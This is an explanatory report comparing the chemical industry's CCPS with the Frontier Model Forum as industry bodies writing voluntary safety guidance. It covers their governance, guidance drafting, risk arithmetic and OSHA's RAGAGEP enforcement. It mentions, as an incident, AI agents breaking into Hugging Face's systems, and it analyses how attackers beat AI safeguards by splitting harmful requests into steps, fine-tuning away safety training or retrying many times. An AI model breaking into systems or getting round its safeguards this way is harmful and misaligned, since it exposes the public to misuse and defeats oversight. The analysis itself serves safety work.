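# Industry-funded process safety bodies as a model for AI safety guidance

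## What the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Frontier Model Forum are

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) is a non-profit body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the US professional society for chemical engineers. It is funded by companies that make, store or handle hazardous chemicals, and it publishes technical advice on preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) does comparable work in artificial intelligence. It is funded by a few leading AI developers and publishes guidance on preventing severe harm from the most capable models. Both bodies produce consensus guidance, meaning technical advice that experts from several companies have agreed on and that is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. CCPS has done this for forty years and the Forum for three, so CCPS is a useful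 precedent for what an industry body can do for AI safety, provided that the conditions behind its influence exist in AI or could be created there.

### Bhopal and the founding of CCPS

Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The water set off a release of toxic gas, which spread over nearby neighbourhoods. In its annual report for 2025, CCPS (2026) puts the toll at more than 3,000 deaths and over 100,000 injuries. Counts of the injured vary widely, and AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* gives a figure of almost 500,000.

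Accidents of this kind are the subject of process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle hazardous materials. It differs from the prevention of injuries such as falls, cuts and crushed fingers, and a plant can do well at one while neglecting the other. A manager who tracks working days lost to injury learns very little about whether the relief valve on a storage tank would open when needed. Scott Berger, a former director of CCPS, recalled in AIChE's *Center for Chemical Process Safety Marks 30 Years* (2015) that before the 1980s the industry thought of safety mainly as preventing personal injuries. Companies did practise process safety, he said, but not "in a consistent or reliable way". Reference works were scarce, and the few organised efforts to inform engineers included two annual AIChE symposia, one on ammonia plants, dating from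 1955, and one on loss prevention, dating from 1967.

In February 1985, leaders from several chemical companies asked AIChE to launch a major initiative on process safety. According to Berger, the companies had examined their own practices and found that keeping a process safe clearly took much more chemical engineering than keeping workers free of injury. That finding helps explain why they chose an engineering society. AIChE's Council, as its board of directors was then called, approved the creation of CCPS on 23 March 1985, and CCPS began with 39 charter members. It published its first book that year, *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*, on methods for identifying what can go wrong in a plant.

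### Who pays for CCPS, and who runs it

By January 2026 CCPS had nearly 300 member organisations, in 49 countries by its own count. The best-known members are oil and chemical companies such as ExxonMobil, Shell, BASF, Dow and Saudi Aramco. The membership list in the annual report also includes drug makers, mining companies, the chipmakers Intel and Micron, engineering consultancies, insurers such as FM Global, and a few public bodies, among them the Los Angeles City Fire Department and the Korea Gas Safety Corporation. CCPS is one of AIChE's industry groups, which are open to government laboratories, universities and non-profits as well as companies. The published membership terms cover dues and benefits but set no safety standard for applicants.

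CCPS membership fees depend on the type of organization. Chemical and petroleum manufacturers pay according to their annual sales of those products, and drug makers according to their sales of pharmaceuticals. CCPS staff use the company's annual report to propose a fee, then settle it with the company. Consultants, engineering firms, insurers and equipment makers pay a flat $8,200 a year. Trade associations and government bodies pay the same, or less if they accept fewer benefits. In return, a member gets a vote on which projects CCPS takes up, free copies of that year's books, and a place for its experts on the committees that write them.

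Three bodies steer CCPS's work. Every member company has at least one representative on the Technical Steering Committee, which selects projects and meets in person twice a year. A Planning Board looks for gaps in the programme. A Governing Board oversees both, sets strategy and approves the projects the committee selects. AIChE's chief executive, the treasurer of AIChE's board and two of that board's directors automatically have seats on the Governing Board. Most of the other seats go to people from member companies, which in 2025 included BP, ExxonMobil, SABIC and BASF. CCPS's executive director, Shakeel Kadri, who previously ran process safety at the industrial gas company Air Products, chairs the Governing Board.

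CCPS lists a staff of ten, so volunteers from member companies do most of the writing. AIChE's *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety* (2025) reports more than 100 books since 1985. CCPS also offers free software for screening risks, courses for students and working engineers, a members' database of more than 875 incidents, and a professional certification that nearly 600 people hold. Its most widely read publication is the *Process Safety Beacon*, a monthly page on a real accident and its lessons, which appears in over 40 languages and reaches an estimated one million readers. These are CCPS's own figures, and they don't show whether or how plants use the material.

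None of this gives CCPS authority over a plant. The annual report describes no inspections of members or penalties for them. The closest thing to an audit is a pair of tools that companies use to assess themselves. CCPS also sets a professional certification exam, but it tests individual engineers. As far as the published terms show, a company can remain a member as long as it pays, even if it ignores the guidance in the CCPS books it buys.

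CCPS is also separate from Responsible Care, the code of conduct that chemical trade associations set for their members. In the United States, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade and lobbying association, runs that programme and requires its members to accept it. The two are easy to confuse because many large companies take part in both. Studies of whether Responsible Care improved its members' conduct apply only partly to CCPS, because they examine a trade association's code.

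### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The founders were acting on harms they expected, as there had been no AI accident comparable to Bhopal. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, and the news items on the Forum's *Publications* page list no later members. All six members are American companies. No Chinese developer belongs, nor does Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

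Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum uses a looser test for membership, under which a frontier model is any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum says it chose a broad definition deliberately, to include more of the firms able to contribute. Legislators have instead preferred a fixed threshold for the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York.

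The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. In all three, it focuses on severe risks to the public, especially the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or to carry out advanced cyberattacks. Like process safety, which does not deal with slips and falls, the Forum does not mainly work on everyday faults such as biased or inaccurate answers.

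Much of the Forum's guidance concerns safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards each requires. A framework might say that once a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company will not release it without specified protections. The Forum calls these documents "frontier AI frameworks", and between April 2025 and February 2026 it published five technical reports on putting them into practice. By the end of July 2026 it had also issued 18 shorter issue briefs. Members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool of research money from the four founders and several philanthropic donors. In November 2025 the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

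Unlike CCPS, the Frontier Model Forum sets safety conditions for admission. According to its *Membership* page, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have a review process that could delay or suspend a model's deployment, and must support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and paying for it for at least three years. A developer with no safety policy would not qualify. But the page sets out no later check on whether members still meet the criteria, and the company that built a model still decides whether to hold it back.

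The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, which comes from members' fees. These sums would fit four founders paying $500,000 each in the first year and six members paying the same in the second, though the report does not state the fee or the number of staff. The only staff count is in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, a copy of the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, which lists one employee. The executive director, Chris Meserole, had started in October 2023, and the next hire came in March 2024. Even if the Forum has grown several times over since then, its income remains tiny beside the resources of the companies it advises, and like CCPS it has to rely on them for expertise.

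Each voting member appoints one director to the Forum's board. The six directors listed in the annual report include Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs. Most of the six appear from their titles to work on policy. The technical discussion takes place below the board, in working groups. In the one on biological risk, for example, company specialists meet outside experts every two months. In its founding announcement, the Forum also promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy (Frontier Model Forum, 2023), but the annual report does not list one.

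### A professional society and an industry association

Both bodies take companies' money and rely on companies' experts, but CCPS, unlike the Forum, is part of an engineers' society, AIChE. AIChE had more than 46,000 individual members in 2015, and its members elect its board. That year's eight candidates for director came from four companies, three universities and the US Environmental Protection Agency. AIChE is a charitable organisation under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers bodies with charitable, scientific or educational purposes.

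The Frontier Model Forum is a standalone organization with 501(c)(6) tax status, the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, which promote the common interests of a line of business. Such organizations may lobby without limit. The Forum says it does not lobby, although it answers government requests for comment and testified at a congressional hearing in June 2026.

An organisation's behaviour depends less on its tax status than on whether anyone other than the companies funding it has a say. CCPS and the Forum differ on this, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. CCPS exists only as part of AIChE, whose board could presumably reshape it, and AIChE has a reputation among working engineers and academics to protect. Yet two of the AIChE directors on CCPS's Governing Board in 2025 worked for Eastman and Dow, both CCPS members, and company representatives held most of the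 seats. So although the companies do not own AIChE, they still have a large say in CCPS. At the Forum, no outside institution holds a seat, and if the member firms agreed to drop a subject, nobody within the organisation would have standing to object.

CCPS has a broader membership than the Forum, which may be an important difference. Its members include insurers that price the risk of an explosion, consultants who advise hundreds of plants, and a fire department. These organisations have their own reasons to want sound guidance, and they can pass it on to companies that have never joined. Smaller manufacturers also join to learn from larger ones. The Forum's only members are AI developers, all very large firms with their own safety staff.

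| | CCPS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Founding event | Bhopal gas release, December 1984; founded March 1985 | No accident; joint announcement by four developers, July 2023 |
| Funders | Members, through dues that rise with sales for manufacturers and are $8,200 a year for most others | Member firms, through fees; revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year |
| Number of members | Nearly 300 organisations | Six companies |
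| Governance | Board of AIChE officers and company representatives, within a professional society | Board with one director from each member firm, in a stand-alone association |
| Outputs | More than 100 books, a monthly accident bulletin, software, courses, certification, an incident database | 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, an information-sharing agreement, research grants |
| Powers | No published power to inspect or punish members | Safety criteria for admission; no published power to inspect or punish members |

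### Other AI industry bodies

Several other organisations do part of this work. Partnership on AI brings companies together with civil society groups, academics and news organisations, and covers a much wider range of subjects, including media and labour. MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its standard tests of how fast AI hardware and software run, has also developed tests of how models respond to hazardous requests. The Coalition for Secure AI, hosted by the standards organisation OASIS Open, develops open guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attack.

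The founding of a newer group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, more closely resembles that of CCPS because an accident prompted it. Nvidia and its partners launched the alliance in July 2026 to build and share open-source security tools, days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face. The 37 founding members do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. Members take on no legally binding obligations, according to Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance*.

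The Forum remains the closest counterpart to CCPS because its members are the companies that run the hazardous technology. They fund it and lend it their specialists, and it focuses mostly on rare, severe harm. It mainly produces technical guidance on managing that harm, and it cannot force anyone to follow it. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a separate standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but it had no record yet to compare with that of CCPS.

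A body that cannot compel companies to act can still change what they do in five main ways. It can write guidance, which engineers may adopt because it saves them from solving a hard problem alone. Regulators can adopt that guidance and give it the force of law. Companies can use the body to share information about incidents, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), that they would otherwise keep to themselves. The body can teach engineers about hazards before they are responsible for managing them. It can also create peer pressure, since a company that meets its competitors' safety staff several times a year may not want to lag behind.

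## How member companies write technical guidance together

CCPS follows a set procedure for its books. Member companies choose the subject and lend experts, a paid contractor often drafts the text, and peer reviewers comment on it before publication. The Forum's technical reports also come from discussions among member firms, but they cover a much newer technology and give engineers far less material for calculations.

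### From proposal to printed book

A planning committee first decides whether a subject needs a CCPS book. According to CCPS, the committee checks earlier books for overlap and contradictions, sets the scope and intended readers, and chooses the format, which may be a video or a training tool instead of a book. The committee can also fill gaps in earlier books. For example, CCPS has a project on spinoffs and carve-outs, in which a company separates part of its business, because its 2010 book on mergers and acquisitions did not fully cover them. Such a deal can leave a plant without the engineers who knew its hazards. Members pick the subjects, however, so a subject that would embarrass all of them may never get a committee.

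CCPS next asks for volunteers. A project subcommittee has at least eight professionals from member companies that make or use chemicals, and no company may send more than one. That rule brings in experience from several kinds of plant and stops a single firm from basing the book on its own practices alone. The rule reserves no seats for plant operators, nearby residents or regulators.

Each volunteer gives about four hours a month, and the chair about two hours a week. Eight volunteers together give about 32 hours a month, less than one person's working week. That is very little for a long technical book, so the subcommittee can hire a writer. It draws up a request for proposals, gives bidders about 30 days and recommends a winner. The CCPS director then approves the contract. The contractor is usually a consultancy. One of them, ABS Group, advertises in a marketing page called *Improving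 Process Safety Performance* that it has co-authored many CCPS texts.

A single writer makes the text coherent, and a consultant has usually seen more plants than any one company's engineer. But consultancies also earn money by applying the methods the books describe, which gives them a reason to favour elaborate ones. This bias is possible but has not been documented. The subcommittee is there to catch it, though its members have only a few hours for the work.

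A part-time project manager, whom CCPS calls its consultant, coordinates the work, runs the budget and keeps the minutes. The manager also makes sure that the competing companies obey antitrust law, which forbids them to fix prices or divide up markets. Once the detailed outline is ready, the manager closes the subcommittee to new members, and anyone who objects to the scope after that can do so only as a reviewer.

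While the contractor writes, the subcommittee compiles a glossary and a bibliography and reviews the drafts. Its mixed membership is most useful during this review, since advice that suits a refinery running day and night may be wrong for a drug maker that works in small batches. The danger is that when two companies disagree, the subcommittee will settle the argument the quickest way, by describing both practices and recommending neither.

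Peer reviewers then read the final draft, and the subcommittee must consider their comments and reply "as appropriate". Review this late is good at catching errors of fact but less effective at changing a book's structure or basic approach, because the contractor has already spent most of the budget on them.

Finally, the text goes to the publisher, Wiley, with a disclaimer at the front. For example, in CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety Knowledge Management*, AIChE, the committee members, their employers and the contractor, PSRG, decline to guarantee that the contents are correct. Companies would probably lend fewer experts without this protection. The disclaimer leaves the engineer who uses the book responsible for checking that the advice fits the plant.

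### What a mature method lets an engineer calculate

At its best, this procedure produces a method that an engineer can apply by hand. In *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), CCPS set out a way to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. The engineer picks one accident and one event that could start it, and estimates how many times a year that event happens. The engineer then lists the safeguards that could each stop the accident alone and assigns each a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying the event's yearly frequency by these probabilities gives the expected number of accidents a year, which the engineer compares with a target.

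Suppose that a reactor produces heat and needs cooling water, and that the cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two safeguards stand between that failure and a burst vessel. An alarm tells an operator to stop the feed, and this fails one time in ten. An automatic system floods the reactor with cold liquid, and this fails one time in a hundred. If the two are independent, the accident frequency is

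0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is 0.00001 a year, the plant falls short by a factor of ten. One more independent safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1 would close the gap.

Independence carries most of the weight in this sum. Suppose now that the alarm and the automatic system both take their reading from one temperature sensor, and that the sensor sticks with probability 0.005 when it matters. Each safeguard still fails as often as before, 0.1 and 0.01 of the time, but the sensor now accounts for 0.005 of each figure. Write *c* for the probability of the shared cause, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the probabilities that each safeguard fails for reasons of its own when the sensor works. The probability that both fail is then

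*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0955 × 0.0050 ≈ 0.0055.

It was 0.001 when the safeguards were independent. The accident frequency rises to about 0.00055 a year, or once in 1,800 years. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because neither has become less reliable.

| Safeguards | Probability that all fail | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
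| Three, independent | 0.0001 | 0.00001 (meets the target) |
| Two on one sensor | about 0.0055 | about 0.00055 |
| Two on one sensor, plus an independent third | about 0.00055 | about 0.000055 |
| Three on one sensor | about 0.005 | about 0.0005 |

Even an independent third safeguard now leaves the plant more than five times over its target. Connecting the third safeguard to the same sensor would barely lower the accident rate, since sensor failures alone will cause about 0.0005 accidents a year however many devices depend on the sensor. The plant should therefore buy a second sensor before a third safeguard.

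The figures are rough, and engineers commonly work in powers of ten when they use the method. But they can base the figures on plants' records of failures and on tests, such as tripping a shutdown system on purpose every year to see whether it works.

### What the Forum's reports contain

Eight of the Frontier Model Forum's 18 issue briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. The five technical reports are more detailed, and the first report comes closest to an engineering manual.

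The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. A relative assessment compares the model's scores on standard tests with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe. A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific skill that experts think would-be attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm, such as the laboratory technique for making a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless imitation of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer measures how much more often the helped group succeeds. A relative assessment takes fewer resources than the other two and is often enough to clear a weaker model. If it cannot clear the model, the developer moves on to the other two.

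The report contains much usable advice. It advises developers to prompt the models they compare in the same way, and to check that the test questions were not in the training data. It also advises them to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because attackers can often get round refusals. The Forum suggests control groups and adequate sample sizes for threat simulations. It labels most of this advice "common good practices" or "early candidate practices", and adds that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously connects evidence to conclusions about safety. It also discusses preregistration, in which a team writes down its method before the test so that it cannot change the method to suit the results, and notes both the benefits and the reasons a developer might skip it.

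The report gives a few numbers, mostly for how long assessments take: days for a relative assessment, and a few days to a couple of weeks for a bottleneck assessment. It sets no pass mark. It comes closest when it suggests that a bottleneck remains in place if a novice using the model performs "well below" an expert with a doctorate, but it doesn't specify how far below. It also says that developers may exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, but doesn't give the amount. The report acknowledges that experts have no agreed method for turning the result of a threat simulation into an estimate of real-world risk.

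The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) covers what a developer should look for before any testing begins and how much risk it should accept. It surveys members' safety frameworks. All six members cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. A typical framework has two thresholds. A model reaches the first when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The second is a judgement about whether, with those safeguards in place, the developer may release the model or continue training it. Members state both thresholds in words rather than numbers. The report's figures, such as economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, indicate what counts as a catastrophe but don't help determine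 whether a model is close to causing one.

The report describes two baselines against which a developer can measure the risk a new model adds. One is a fixed date, such as 2023. The other is what people can already do with existing tools, including rivals' models. The Forum points out that the second baseline permits "risk creep". For example, if ten successive models each raise the risk by 5% over the level before them, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%.

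Members had not agreed on one baseline. Under their frameworks as of June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon looked at what a model added to existing tools. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model without comparable protection, provided it announced the change, confirmed that overall risk did not meaningfully rise and kept its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google's adoption of some measures could depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The Forum called the matter an open question that would benefit from a common approach.

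The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers testing by outsiders. An outside assessor can check the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Assessors who repeat a test may find that small changes in a prompt's wording alter the result, and those who review a safety argument may catch a developer treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while one near or past a threshold "might benefit" from independent methods as well. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" but does not say when a developer should commission one. The Forum describes the report's contents as current practice, because prescribed standards did not yet exist, and offers no numerical criteria.

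The Frontier Model Forum's later report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) shows some progress. It was the first in the series to cover a single kind of risk. The Forum found broad agreement on two danger points, a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help. But members had not defined "significantly", which the Forum acknowledged makes safety hard to compare between companies.

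The report prints the members' thresholds side by side, and some are easier to test than others. One of Meta's is the automated takeover of a company-sized network with up-to-date protection. Testers could build such a network and see whether the model breaks in. Google DeepMind's is "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, and someone has to decide how much uplift is sufficient before anyone can test for it.

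### Failure rates and independence in AI

AI developers use layers of protection too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes several that a developer might combine: removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, running separate programs called classifiers to check for dangerous questions and answers, and restricting who may use the model. These layers resemble a chemical plant's closely enough that one can ask for the same two inputs, how likely each safeguard is to fail and the extent to which they fail together.

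The report has neither, though developers might be able to derive a failure rate from some existing evidence. They measure how often a classifier misses harmful text in a test set, and the Forum cites an Anthropic classifier system that withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers. Some developers and outside researchers have also begun to combine such results into estimates of the remaining risk. The Forum attributes the general shortage of figures to a lack of historical data. In its report on thresholds, it notes that risk estimates in nuclear engineering are often based on records of how frequently components have failed, whereas AI developers rely largely on expert judgement.

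More data would solve only part of the problem, because a sensor sticks by accident, while a person trying to misuse a model looks for its weak points and can try again after each refusal. If a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who sends 100 different requests, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate per request therefore means little without some estimate of how many attempts an attacker will make and how quickly the developer will notice. For this reason, the Forum treats the effort needed to get round a safeguard and the resources of likely attackers as inputs to any estimate. The failure rate can also rise after release, when attackers find new methods.

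The Frontier Model Forum's report gives reason to doubt that safety layers fail independently. It warns that a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply if the user breaks the request into steps. It also warns that a classifier made by prompting a language model can miss a harmful request that the user splits into harmless-looking parts. The same trick may therefore defeat both layers, much as one stuck sensor defeats both the alarm and the automatic system. The classifier may also be another copy of the model it guards, in which case the two could well miss the same requests. These warnings don't establish how often the layers fail together, but they are a good reason not to estimate that rate by multiplying the layers' separate failure rates.

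Developers could measure how often safeguards fail together. The Forum describes testing safeguards both singly and in combination, and comparing the results would reveal a shared cause. Suppose refusals fail on 10% of attacks and the classifier fails on 1%. If those failures were independent, both safeguards would fail on about 10 attacks in 10,000. Joint failures on 55 would point to a common weakness as large as the one in the reactor example. This is easier to test in AI than in chemistry, because a developer can simulate 10,000 attacks by computer, whereas no plant can stage 10,000 cooling failures. The results would apply only to the kinds of attack tested, and attackers will invent others. Still, a shared format for reporting single and joint failure rates would let members compare results, and they could agree on the format without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

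### Does consensus settle on what the least willing member accepts?

Critics of guidance by consensus often object that the member with the most to lose from a strict rule can hold out until the others weaken it. The Forum seems especially vulnerable to this because it has only six members, all competitors. A CCPS subcommittee is somewhat larger, and its membership changes from book to book. CCPS's published procedure contains no voting rule. The chair resolves disagreements with the project manager's help, and the minutes go to the subcommittee and CCPS staff, so outsiders cannot tell how often a single company gets its way.

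Parts of the Forum's reports are consistent with the objection. Where members disagree, as they do on baselines, the Forum describes each position without choosing one. Its most concrete suggestion on baselines is that developers might commit to safeguards as strict as the current baseline across the field, and share enough information to show that they are doing so. This would keep any one company from falling behind the rest, but the baseline could still drop if all of them weakened their safeguards together.

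Guidance may also be vague because nobody knows the answer. A single company writing alone could not have put a reliable number on "significant" help with a cyberattack either. But ignorance explains much less of the vagueness about what developers should do. Members did not need a better science of risk to recommend an outside assessment for every model that crosses a danger threshold. The Forum's practical reason for caution is that few organisations can yet do such assessments well, which would justify a recommendation with exceptions. "Where appropriate" leaves the whole decision to the developer, and the more likely explanation for that wording seems to be the reluctance of at least some members.

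The reports are also franker than they would be if members simply vetoed whatever they disliked. *Frontier Mitigations* acknowledges that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, which is awkward for companies that rely on that training. Researchers had already published the finding, so the admission did the companies little harm, but a determined objector could have kept it out.

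The objection is also weaker because the guidance is voluntary. A company can approve demanding advice that it has no immediate plan to follow, though it has more reason to resist during drafting if it expects a regulator to make the advice binding later. CCPS's layer of protection method also avoids much of the conflict. It gives engineers a way to calculate the frequency of an accident, and each company sets its own target. Companies that would never agree on an acceptable level of risk can still agree on how to calculate it, and a regulator or an insurer can then ask to see the result.

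Defenders of industry guidance argue that only practitioners know enough to write it. The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of this claim when it says it draws on its members' "technical and operational expertise". The claim is plainly right for some subjects. Outsiders cannot easily find out how a model changes during its last weeks of training, or which safeguards slow a product so much that its developer would switch them off.

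Outsiders know a great deal about testing methods. For its report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum drew on publications by the British and American governments' AI institutes, the research organisation RAND and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CCPS similarly uses consultancies, and the people who draft its books often work for none of the companies that run the plants. Practitioners have to take part because of what they know, but they do not have to be the only ones who decide what goes into the text.

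### Who reviews the drafts

Outside review is the main check on a group of companies that writes its own guidance, and the two bodies arrange it differently. CCPS advertises on its website for peer reviewers for each project, and its procedure requires the subcommittee to consider their comments before publication. This check is limited because the subcommittee decides which comments to accept and many likely volunteers work in the same industry. But a reviewer who finds a mistake can get it corrected before an engineer relies on it.

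The Frontier Model Forum consults outsiders on some subjects. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is based on discussions with the wider biosafety community as well as member firms, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also draws on outside experts. For its cyber report, the Forum mentions only discussions among its members. According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*, all material on that subject goes through "rigorous expert review" before release, partly to keep dangerous details out. The reports on thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments do not name their reviewers, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone outside the six companies checked them.

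The Frontier Model Forum lets anyone comment after publication, through an email address at the end of each of those three reports. This suits a subject on which the authors expect to change their minds, but only if the Forum publishes revised versions. On 10 September 2026, its list of publications included no second edition of any of the five technical reports.

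## How voluntary guidance enters law and regulation

No law specifically requires a chemical company to follow a CCPS book, but the advice in one can still count against the company in an enforcement case. This is because US process safety regulation requires companies to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), and engineering societies and industry bodies write many of these practices. Lawmakers have begun to put similar phrases into AI law, but they attach weaker duties to them.

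### From a book to a citation

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. Its process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, took effect on 26 May 1992. OSHA wrote it to prevent catastrophic releases of hazardous chemicals or limit their consequences (OSHA, 1992). The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), covers processes that involve certain flammable gases and liquids or a listed chemical above a threshold quantity.

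OSHA first proposed to refer to codes and standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal that hears companies' challenges to OSHA's citations, recounted how the wording changed in *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc* (2018). Commenters warned that some codes might be out of date and asked that companies also be free to use internal standards and manufacturers' recommendations. They also suggested the phrase that OSHA adopted. The result is a performance standard, which states what a company must achieve and lets it choose how.

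Suppose a reaction at a plant can overheat and force a foaming mixture of liquid and gas through a relief valve. Sizing a valve for such a mixture requires a special method, and CCPS publishes one. If the plant's engineers use that method and record it in the safety information the standard requires, the company has chosen it as the RAGAGEP for that valve and must document that the valve complies with it.

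An inspector later finds that the valve is smaller than the method calls for. The inspector can cite the company for failing to document that the valve complies, because an undersized valve does not. The citation describes the hazard and names the practice the company selected. If the company selected none, the inspector names a published practice that fits, introduced by the words "such as". The company must also correct the fault before further use or take precautions that keep the plant safe until it can, and an inspector can cite it separately if it does neither.

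CCPS has influenced the standard in other ways. OSHA never defined RAGAGEP in the rule, so when it began a special programme of refinery inspections, it borrowed a definition from a CCPS book on mechanical integrity. In 2013 it said that the CCPS wording was not an official definition but matched what it had intended. An appendix to the standard, *Sources of Further Information (Nonmandatory)*, lists CCPS first, followed by guideline books, including the 1985 book on hazard evaluation.

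Most of CCPS's output never becomes RAGAGEP, however. The standard requires good engineering practice for equipment, for inspections and tests, and for their frequency. In the memorandum *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2015), Thomas Galassi, OSHA's director of enforcement programmes, told inspectors how to apply the term. He pointed out that many CCPS publications deal with management systems, which fall outside the standard's RAGAGEP provisions. Inspectors could still use such publications as background to help them recognise a hazard or a feasible way to reduce it.

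A company can also bind itself by using a CCPS method. In the earlier example of a reactor that loses its cooling water, a layer of protection analysis showed that the plant fell short of the company's own target and needed another safeguard. If the company listed the safeguard as an action to take and then did nothing, an inspector could cite the company. Galassi named layer of protection analyses among the studies that can have this effect.

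### The dispute over "shall" and "should"

Galassi's memorandum of June 2015 sorted the sources of good practice by how they were produced and put CCPS books among the "non-consensus" documents. OSHA uses "consensus" for documents written under rules like those of the American National Standards Institute, which require diverse and broadly representative committees. Experts from several companies agree on the text of CCPS books, but a CCPS subcommittee does not have to meet those requirements. Galassi wrote that OSHA "may accept" such material where it applies and is appropriate.

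The memorandum led to a lawsuit over how it treated the words "shall" and "should". In engineering documents, "shall" marks a minimum requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Galassi told inspectors to presume a violation if a company departed from a "shall". If it departed from a "should", they were to look for evidence that its alternative protected people at least as well, or that the recommendation did not apply to its plant. Companies that chose not to follow a recommendation therefore bore a burden of proof.

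Three trade associations challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court: the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the refiners' group American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM). OSHA settled and issued a replacement, *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016), in May 2016.

| Situation | 2015 memorandum | 2016 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
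| Company departs from a "shall" in the practice it adopted | OSHA presumes a violation | OSHA presumes a violation, but the company may explain why its approach is good practice |
| Company departs from a "should" | Inspector looks for proof that the alternative is as protective, or that the advice does not apply | No presumption; the company need not document the departure if it documents that its equipment meets RAGAGEP |
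| Company does what the document says it "should not" | OSHA presumes a violation | No presumption |
| Company uses an internal standard | It must protect at least as well as published practice | It must itself be recognised good practice |
| Non-consensus documents | OSHA "may accept" them; CCPS named | OSHA "will accept" widely adopted ones where they fit; CCPS not named |

Galassi described the new text as a clarification that changed nothing of substance. AFPM (2016) announced that OSHA had addressed "all of our primary concerns". The wording supports AFPM's account, because the second version no longer required a company that ignored a recommendation to have evidence that its own method was as safe. The revision had mixed effects for CCPS. It removed CCPS's name but promised more firmly that OSHA would accept widely adopted documents like those CCPS publishes.

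The weaker rule has a reasonable defense. The people who draft guidance often work for the companies that will have to follow it, so if every "should" can lead to a citation, they have a reason to leave out ambitious advice. AFPM made a broader version of this argument when it claimed that the 2015 memorandum would undermine industry safety efforts. Its announcement offered no evidence, and it had an obvious interest, but drafters do have this incentive. The weaker rule removes it, but also lets a company disregard recommended practice and wait for an inspector to show that its own practice is inadequate.

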